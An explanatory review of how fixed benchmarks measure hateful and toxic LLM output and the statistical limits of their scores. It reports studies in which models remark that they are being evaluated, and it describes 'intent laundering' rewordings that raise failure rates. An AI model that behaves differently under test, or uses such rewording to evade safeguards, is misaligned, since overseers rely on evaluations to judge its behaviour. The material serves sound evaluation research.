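# Limits of fixed benchmarks for measuring harmful content generated by large language models

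## How a fixed test measures harmful output

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of text. Those collections contain insults, slurs and hate speech, and the models can produce the same kinds of language. Developers, researchers and outside auditors usually use a fixed benchmark, also called a static benchmark, to measure how often a model does this. The benchmark is a set of prompts or texts, with a scoring rule, that stays the same from one test to the next. The result is typically a failure rate, the share of test prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer.

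Most safety testing takes this form. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and that 81% cover only risks their makers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts. A failure rate depends on a series of choices, and changing almost any of them would give a different number for the same model.

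### From prompt to rate

A test begins by giving the model a prompt, which may be half a sentence to continue, a question, or a whole conversation. Because models usually pick each word partly at random, testers often collect several responses to the same prompt.

A scorer then judges each answer. The scorer can be a human rater, a detector (a classifier trained to recognise hate speech or toxic text) or an LLM judge (a second language model instructed to label the first model's output). Many scorers return a grade, so the tester also needs a threshold, the grade at which an answer starts to count as harmful. Finally, the tester averages the labels to get the rate of harmful answers.

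A model's measured failure rate depends on the threshold at which a text counts as harmful. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable the verdicts of LLM judges are, gives two versions of a judge's instructions. One asks for a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic". The other uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which a 2 means slightly insensitive language in a text that is not harmful overall, and a 3 means a partial violation of the policy. To calculate a failure rate from that scale, researchers have to decide whether harm begins at 2, 3 or 4. Human ratings require a similar decision. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had at least three raters label each text "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". They discarded the "not sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting both "very toxic" and "toxic" as 1, so a death threat and a mild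 insult could receive the same score.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The prototype for this kind of test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which dates from a time when language models mostly continued a text and did not yet hold conversations. The researchers took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective API, a free toxicity detector from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which returns a number between 0 and 1. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range. A random draw would have included few toxic sentences, since only about 2% of the documents in the collection scored 0.5 or higher.

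RealToxicityPrompts then cut each of its 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were toxic by Perspective's score, and about 77,000 were not. Each model under test wrote 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Perspective scored every continuation, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

Three metrics turn these scores into results. Gehman and colleagues introduced the first two. The third comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, a suite of tests that includes RealToxicityPrompts, and Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, define all three side by side:

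- **Expected maximum toxicity:** take the highest score among the continuations of each prompt, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability:** the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches the threshold.
- **Toxic fraction:** the share of all continuations that reach the threshold.

Suppose a model continues the invented prompt "The people who moved in upstairs are full of" five times, with toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.64. The prompt contributes the highest score, 0.64, to expected maximum toxicity. Because one of the five continuations scores above 0.5, the prompt also contributes a 1 to toxicity probability and has a toxic fraction of 0.20. If the highest score were 0.48 instead, the first value would fall only to 0.48, while the other two would drop to zero.

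The first two metrics also depend on how many continuations the tester collects, because more attempts give more chances of a toxic one. Gehman and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without a prompt. The same model's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100.

Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic, so it is easy to misread as the share of all continuations that are toxic. GPT-3 scored 0.50 on the non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk and continuations were independent, a model with a share *p* of toxic continuations would score 1 − (1 − *p*)^25, which reaches 0.50 when *p* is only about 2.7%. With five continuations per prompt, the same model would score about 0.13. Real prompts differ in risk, so GPT-3's true average is somewhat above 2.7%. HELM uses five continuations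 for each of 1,000 prompts and takes toxic fraction as its main metric, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the original paper, even though both come from "RealToxicityPrompts".

Welbl and colleagues point out that a Perspective score expresses how likely a text is to be toxic, so a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that the detector is more confident, not that the text is worse. Expected maximum toxicity therefore measures how confident the detector was about the highest-scoring continuation, and reveals little about how severe that continuation was. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) add in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic texts, which does not resemble real conversation.

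The length limit can also affect the measurement. Welbl and colleagues observed that 20 tokens can be too little context for a judgement, and that cutting a text off after a fixed number of tokens sometimes shortens an innocent word to a vulgar one, which triggers the detector.

### What counts as harmful

The discussion so far assumes that the scorer applies the right notion of harm. Three notions are in common use, and they only partly overlap.

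Under Perspective's definition, a *toxic* comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues note that the people who labelled the training data used a looser rule, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave.

*Hate speech* is text that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexuality. Beyond that core, definitions differ. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. Three elements describe merely offensive language: some form of communication, a target, and problematic content. Hate speech also requires a fourth, that the attack is motivated by inherent characteristics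 attributed to a group and shared among its members. The other ten appear in only some definitions, such as a list of the characteristics that count, or whether hate can be implicit.

*Disallowed content* is whatever a developer's policy forbids its model to write. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) prohibits hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs, insults and demeaning language. It allows the model to quote or describe such content in a critical or educational setting.

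A worked case in that document shows how much the three notions can differ. A user writes that he is a short, balding computer science professor and asks the model to roast him. The model jokes about his height and hairline. Judged without the request, the answer is rude, and a rater applying the toxicity definition could fairly label it toxic. It is not hate speech, because it doesn't attack a religion, ethnicity or sexuality. Under OpenAI's policy, the model is right to answer this way and would violate the policy by refusing.

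The disagreement can also go the other way. Another user asks for a cheerful classified ad for a roommate, ending with "No white people". The ad breaks OpenAI's policy but contains no insult or swearword for a toxicity detector to pick up. Whether it is hate speech depends on the wording of the definition. Under the shortest definition that Melis and colleagues built, which refers to "malevolent intentions", the answer is arguable. A longer version includes calls for exclusion among its examples, and the ad clearly fits.

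Some answers cannot be labelled without the prompt. OpenAI's policy allows the model to translate or summarise hateful text the user supplies, but not to write the same text unasked. A scorer that sees only the output cannot tell the two cases apart.

Developers' published results depend on how they divide harmful content into categories. In its report on the GPT-5.2 models, OpenAI counted an answer as a success if it contained nothing disallowed under the relevant policy, and listed hate, harassment and extremism as separate categories. In its report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave a single "hate (aggregate)" figure that combined hate with threatening harassment and extremist propaganda. The "hate" figures in the two reports therefore cover different content.

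### Tests of generators and tests of detectors

RealToxicityPrompts measures whether a model writes toxic text, while other benchmarks measure whether a classifier recognises it. HateCheck, a widely used example from 2021, consists of 3,901 constructed texts with correct labels, about 68% of them hateful. The classifier labels every text, and the tester compares its labels with the correct ones. The usual summary is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags) into one number between 0 and 1.

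The two families of tests measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. People sometimes cite their results as if they were interchangeable. The second kind of test still matters for the first, because the detector's mistakes affect the generator's score.

As harmful answers become rarer, the detector's false alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of a model's answers are hateful, the detector correctly flags 0.8% of all answers and wrongly flags another 4.95%, so the tester reports a rate of 5.75%. For a second model that gives hateful answers twice as often, the reported rate is 6.5%, only about an eighth higher.

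After Welbl and colleagues applied strong measures to reduce a model's toxicity, their human raters often disagreed with the high automatic toxicity scores that remained. Refusals can also cause false alarms. OpenAI, which offers a free detector, warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content the model declines to produce.

An LLM judge also needs a detector test, because it is itself a detector and its behaviour depends on its instructions. Melis and colleagues had three language models classify texts from HateCheck and two other collections, and varied only the definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition affected the results, but not in the same way for every model. More detail sometimes reduced missed cases and sometimes reduced false alarms. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) cites similar earlier work, including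 a finding that LLM-based moderation systems judge the same content inconsistently.

Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective. Of these, 83 treated it as a system to test, and 61 used it as the measuring instrument in evaluations of language models.

### Why people fix the test, and what changes anyway

A fixed test gives every model the same prompts and the same scorer, so a difference between two models' results cannot come from one having had harder questions. HELM was created because earlier evaluations lacked this consistency. By HELM's estimate, they had covered only 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM ran 30 models under the same conditions.

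A fixed test also lets others repeat and check a measurement, and lets a developer see whether a new version has become worse. It is cheap to run when a machine does the scoring. This allowed Welbl and colleagues to test most of their model variants on all 100,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, about 2.5 million texts per variant, while their human raters judged 300 texts per variant. Human rating is more expensive, and somebody has to read the material. For a first, rough comparison of models on a known type of harm, it is hard to think of a better method.

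What the tester holds constant, however, is a file of prompts and a written procedure. Four other things can move.

Language changes as people coin new slurs and coded expressions, and a prompt set from 2020 contains none that appeared later. The scorer can change too. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without always announcing it, so when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, the number of toxic prompts had roughly halved. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of December 2026. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives comparison figures for older models that may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. It also cautions against direct comparison with scores from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

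The fourth is the model's familiarity with the prompts. A developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the test items or close variants of them, and the score then improves whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere. High scores also make it harder to tell models apart, a problem known as saturation. In the same card, OpenAI guarded against familiarity in a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. An automated attacker that had not been used to produce the training data wrote half of the prompts in each test.

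## What a benchmark score allows one to conclude

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 hateful requests to a model and the scorer finds no harmful answer. "No failures in 1,000" fully describes the test result, but developers and regulators usually want to know how the model will answer requests that nobody has tested. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. The news site Executive Gov summarizes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as an estimate for a broader population of similar questions.

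Using a benchmark score to predict how a model will respond to questions outside the benchmark requires an assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. Under this assumption, ordinary sampling statistics apply.

### From a clean test to an upper bound

Let *p* be the share of requests in the larger population that would get a harmful answer. If the test prompts are independent draws from that population, each passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

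(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the upper bound on *p* is 0.3%. Up to 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests of the same kind would still be compatible with that result.

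The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.3% would pass such a test one time in twenty. The result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

The textbook error margin is misleading when the measured proportion *s* is zero. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, so the margin is also zero, as though the test had proved the model perfect. This margin relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

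One can also turn the question round and ask how often a model with a known fault would pass. Kaur's figures, for independent prompts, are these:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

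AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. For a fault that appears once in 100 requests, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a mistaken pass below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. Meeting the same threshold takes about 3,000 prompts for a fault that appears once in 1,000 requests and about 30,000 for one that appears once in 10,000, and none of the eight suites has even 3,000.

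Kaur is partly defending benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that is good evidence that it fails on less than 1% of requests. A model with a 1% failure rate would achieve this only 0.5% of the time, while a model with a 0.5% failure rate would achieve it 7.4% of the time, nearly 14 times as often. The same result barely separates a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because models with those rates would achieve it 59% and 77% of the time. A clean result is therefore less informative when the harm is rare, and hateful answers from current models may well be rare.

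### Prompts made from templates

The calculation so far treats every prompt as independent evidence. But test makers often write a small number of sentence patterns and vary them, for instance by putting twenty different groups into the same request for an insulting joke. If the model refuses for nineteen of the groups, it will very probably refuse for the twentieth, so the twentieth prompt adds little evidence.

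Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. The correlation is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if all prompts from a template always get the same result. The effective number of prompts is the total number divided by the design effect.

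If a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, made from 50 templates with 20 prompts each, and the correlation ρ between results from the same template is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 149 independent ones. If none of them produces harmful content, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of harmful output, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 prompts are treated as independent.

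Kaur warns that the effective number is only a rough guide when failures are this rare, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. With the same 50 templates and the same ρ, the bound under that model is about 1%. The test without failures therefore supports a claim between three and seven times weaker than one based on the number of prompts. This range is hard to narrow because a run without failures contains no information about ρ. The tester has to estimate ρ from another language model that did fail on some of the prompts, or assume a value.

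Real tests show effects of this size. Miller recalculated the standard errors of several capability tests to account for related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error tripled, as it would if the test had about a ninth as many questions. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error nearly doubled. A set of hateful prompts translated into ten languages would probably have the same weakness.

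### One prompt, many tries

A tester usually asks each question once or a few times. In actual use, one person can repeat a question many times, and thousands of people may ask similar ones. The chance of at least one harmful answer rises with the number of tries, as it does over the 25 continuations per prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. If each answer independently has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%.

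A model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.2%, since a model with that rate would pass the test about one time in seven. A service can therefore pass without gaming the test and still be likely to produce a harmful answer within the next thousand similar requests.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, repeatedly tested four models on about 225 prompts from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulations and company policies. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness in word choice. All three answers passed for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. The models then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, and 50 or 20 times at higher temperatures. Prompts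 that had looked safe often produced occasional failures, even at temperature 0, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 tries. Models with similar scores on the three-answer test differed by up to a factor of two in failure rate under repeated sampling.

Broadwater's conclusion that short tests underestimate risk needs a qualification. Testing each prompt only three times does not lower the average failure rate, but it makes it hard to tell which prompts account for the failures. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 10% of the time will pass all three tries 73% of the time. The study also counted incoherent answers as failures, so its failure rates do not measure harmful text alone.

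*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports milder results. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a single answer matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and using three answers raised this to 95%. But a majority verdict is a lenient standard for hate speech, because a prompt is still judged "safe" if 3 of its 20 answers are hateful. Anyone who sends that prompt 20 times will probably get at least one hateful answer.

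Repeating prompts also makes it easy to confuse the failure rate per prompt with the rate per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, collected five responses to each, and reported four prompts on which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response is unknown because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses failed. Those responses also cannot be treated as independent. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the error from those averages.

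### What the calculation takes for granted

An upper bound on harm in use depends on five assumptions: the test prompts resemble what people ask, the prompts are independent, the scorer is right, the system in use is the one tested, and the model behaves the same way under test as in use. The correction for templates roughly accounts for prompts that are not independent. Collecting more prompts of the same kind does not make the other four assumptions any more likely to hold.

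The test's resemblance to real requests matters most, because without it the bound no longer holds. A model could respond safely to every kind of request in the test and fail on every kind that the test leaves out. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 when compared with one another and less than 0.06 when compared with the real messages. As Kaur points out, those messages came from ordinary use. The benchmarks may resemble much more closely what people write when they are trying to get harmful answers, but there is no large public collection of such attempts to compare them with.

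Benchmarks can also include prompts that are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A high failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that error rates on its main safety tests do not represent average traffic, because it built the tests around real conversations that its existing models were handling badly.

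A scorer that misses some harmful answers loosens the bound. If it catches a share *s* of them and flags none in *n* prompts, the bound is about 3/(*sn*). With 1,000 prompts and a scorer that catches 80%, the bound rises from 0.3% to just under 0.4%, which is tolerable. But this assumes that the scorer misses harmful answers at random. If it never recognises a particular coded slur, the test gives no bound on answers that contain it.

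The system people use may differ from the tested one even at launch. OpenAI tests its models without the additional filters that protect its products, so its published rates describe the model alone. Other companies build products on these models with their own instructions and settings. Each later update makes the product differ more from the version that was tested.

Testers now have more reason to doubt that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and sometimes remark there that the situation looks like an evaluation. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulated environment. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, an outside tester,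 ran Astra through scenarios designed to elicit deception. It found such remarks in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

These figures come from tests of how a model acts when using software tools, so one cannot assume that they hold for hate speech. A model may notice that it is being tested and behave no differently. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still received far fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. But the count covers only awareness that a model writes down. Astra had no failures in some tests of obeying restrictions, but OpenAI cautions that a clean result "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings".

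### From a failure rate to a frequency in use

Even if all five assumptions hold, a failure rate measures only how often a model responds badly to a certain kind of request. It does not measure how often people make that request or how much harm a bad answer does, and safety benchmarks seldom provide either. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. Of those, 14 justify their scale by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 use their creators' judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason.

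Coverage is just as narrow. Outside the 81% of benchmarks that test only risks defined in advance, 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for example by automatically varying attacks. Five test for problems that are documented in other fields but overlooked in safety testing, and two look for failures nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues assigned these categories by hand and advise reading the counts as trends, but the imbalance would remain even if many disputed cases were reclassified.

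To bring in how often people make a request, they propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024*. The prevalences come from *WildChat*, by Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), a collection of about a million conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's chatbot models. A table in the main text of the review has the refusal rates and results for violence and for sexual content the wrong way round, so those two rows do not follow from the formula. An appendix has them in the right places. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the calculation runs as follows:

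| Category | Refusal rate | Not refused | Prevalence | Expected per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the expected number of sexual answers is nearly ten times as high because people ask for them more often. The same formula also works with the rule of three. If 1,000 hate prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be up to 0.3%. If 0.14% of messages are requests of that kind, the upper bound is about 4 hateful answers per million messages, or about 4,200 a day for a service with a billion daily messages.

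The formula counts every answer that is not a refusal as harmful, although a model can respond to a hateful message by arguing with it, or translate a hateful text for someone who needs to understand it. It also assumes that real requests in a category are as hard to handle as the benchmark's prompts, and that innocent requests never produce harmful answers. In RealToxicityPrompts, however, GPT-3 produced toxic continuations of many harmless sentence openings.

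The prevalence estimates are also uncertain. They depend on a single classifier, OpenAI's moderation tool, which Zhao and colleagues found agreed poorly with another, Detoxify. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When a category is as rare as hate, the classifier's errors can outnumber the actual cases. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot may have attracted people with toxic requests because it was free and anonymous. The same tool found a hate prevalence of 0.03% in Open Assistant, a collection that volunteers wrote for training. At that prevalence, the estimate of 7 hateful answers per 100,000 messages would fall to between 1 and 2.

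Yu and colleagues say they do not aim for precise estimates, and their formula is best used to see which categories differ by a factor of ten or more. In a later example on teenagers' conversations about mental health, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated 46,200 such interactions a month with ChatGPT and 2,300 with Claude, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Two models with the same score can therefore expose very different numbers of people to bad answers.

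### What a score does support

A single harmful answer in a test proves that the model can produce one, and it gives the developer something to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof", and it needs hardly any of the assumptions above. The prompts do not have to be typical or independent, and a person can check the scorer's verdict by reading the answer.

One failure in 520 independent prompts leaves the model's failure rate uncertain, because the result is compatible with rates from about 0.005% to 1.1%. It can even reassure a tester who had expected a rate of 1%, which would have meant about five failures.

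Scores can also be used to compare models under equal conditions, which is the main purpose of fixing a test. Miller advises comparing the models question by question. The variation between easy and hard questions then largely cancels out, which makes the estimated difference between the models more precise without further testing.

Equal conditions are hard to arrange. Chouldechova and colleagues require that the two rates estimate the same quantity and that the scorer errs equally on both systems. Rates are often hard to compare because they come from different numbers of tries. An earlier study reported that Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more cautious models of its time, complied with 31% of a set of prompts when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts unchanged, allowed 50 tries each at a very high temperature, counted a prompt as a success if any answer complied,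 and got a rate of 83%. They used a different scorer, but most of a gap that wide must come from the extra tries and the temperature.

Two equally harmful systems can get different measured rates of harm if the scorer makes different kinds of errors on each. In one example, both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the scorer is right about 80% of the answers from each. Its errors are mostly missed harm on one system and false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. In practice, researchers have noticed that their scorers often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The scorer's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so the tester has to check its errors separately for each model.

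Detecting a small difference between two models takes a large test, even when everything else is equal. If one model fails on 0.5% of prompts and another on 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to Kaur's calculation, which does not use Miller's pairing. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the chance is 23%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful requests that include images, and that the difference was not statistically significant. Without knowing the size of the test, a reader cannot tell whether the two models are about equally safe or the test was too small to show which is better.

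## Prompt sets that wear out, and ways to renew them

A prompt set can distinguish two models only if at least one of them fails some of the prompts, and few sets stay that useful for long. As models improve, the leading ones pass nearly every prompt, and the set becomes saturated. Prompts or close copies of them also end up in training data, which is called contamination. Developers also train models on requests much like those in well-known tests, so a model can learn to react to a test's typical wording instead of the harm behind it. Readers can therefore infer less from a score over time, even though the prompts stay the same.

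Few test makers maintain their prompt sets. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and classed 137 of their code repositories and 96 of their datasets as stale. Of the 195 benchmarks, 57 were published in 2023, the year GPT-4 appeared.

### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models and are close to the highest level any model has reached. If the top models cluster at a level that later models might well exceed, the paper calls this stagnation.

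Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty of that gap. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the two scores, as shares of items answered correctly, and *n* the number of items:

standard error = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error is 0.034, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 or more "high" and values of 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

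That count of 29 depends heavily on one choice. The textbook formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size. With the textbook formula, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as "low". When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two formulas, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, so the ranking is more robust than the count.

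Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of the others test knowledge, reasoning, coding or language skills, so the study provides only indirect evidence about hate speech. More direct evidence comes from *SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. The test's catalogue page from Stanford AIMS, a Stanford lab, reports results for 81 models and describes the set as saturated. Even if a model passes 100 independent prompts, its failure rate could be as high as 3%.

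A score near the ceiling also hides more important differences in a test of harm than in a test of skill. Suppose the best model handles 99.9% of 1,000 hateful requests safely and the fifth-best handles 99.0%. The index is 0.79, so the test counts as highly saturated. But the fifth-best model gives ten harmful answers and the best gives one, a difference that an ordinary significance test would detect. Over a million such requests, the fifth-best model would give 9,000 more harmful answers.

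Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, because regulators often cannot update the lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

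### Contamination and training aimed at the test

A model that has seen a mathematics problem and its solution can simply repeat the solution. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Balloccu and colleagues, who found that about 4.7 million benchmark items had reached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Deleting the exact items from the training data is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can still carry a test's content into training.

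Tests of harmful output probably leak by a different route, safety training, in which developers pair harmful requests with acceptable answers. Training on a published list of hateful requests alone doesn't teach a model how to respond, because the list contains no refusals. With RealToxicityPrompts, training on the web pages that supplied its toxic sentences could even worsen a model's score, because those pages also contain the second halves of the sentences.

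Outsiders find contamination hard to prove because prompts that are new to a model usually differ from the old ones in other ways. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests to a chatbot. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Young suspects contamination, but the 145 new prompts were also of a different kind, and their difficulty could explain much of the drop. The drop also varied between models, and one from IBM lost only 6.5 percentage points. A better experiment would compare public prompts with unpublished ones written in the same way.

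Models can also learn a test's vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on openly sinister words and phrases that people with bad intentions seldom use. Removing these cues while keeping the requests' malicious aim raised the average failure rate of ten models from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench. These figures depend on a language model's judgments of whether the answers were unsafe and usable, and on the assumption that the rewording preserved the requests. But even if half of the judge's verdicts of harm were wrong, the failure rate on AdvBench would still be more than ten times the original.

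AdvBench repeats prompts as well as vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of its 520 prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Finding no harmful responses on AdvBench therefore supports a much weaker upper bound on a model's rate of harmful responses than finding none on 520 independent prompts would.

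Reacting to words can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists several benchmarks for this error, including XSTest, which has handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. A model that refuses whenever a prompt contains an alarming word will do well on AdvBench and badly on XSTest. Running both kinds of test is an easy way to check what the model is reacting to.

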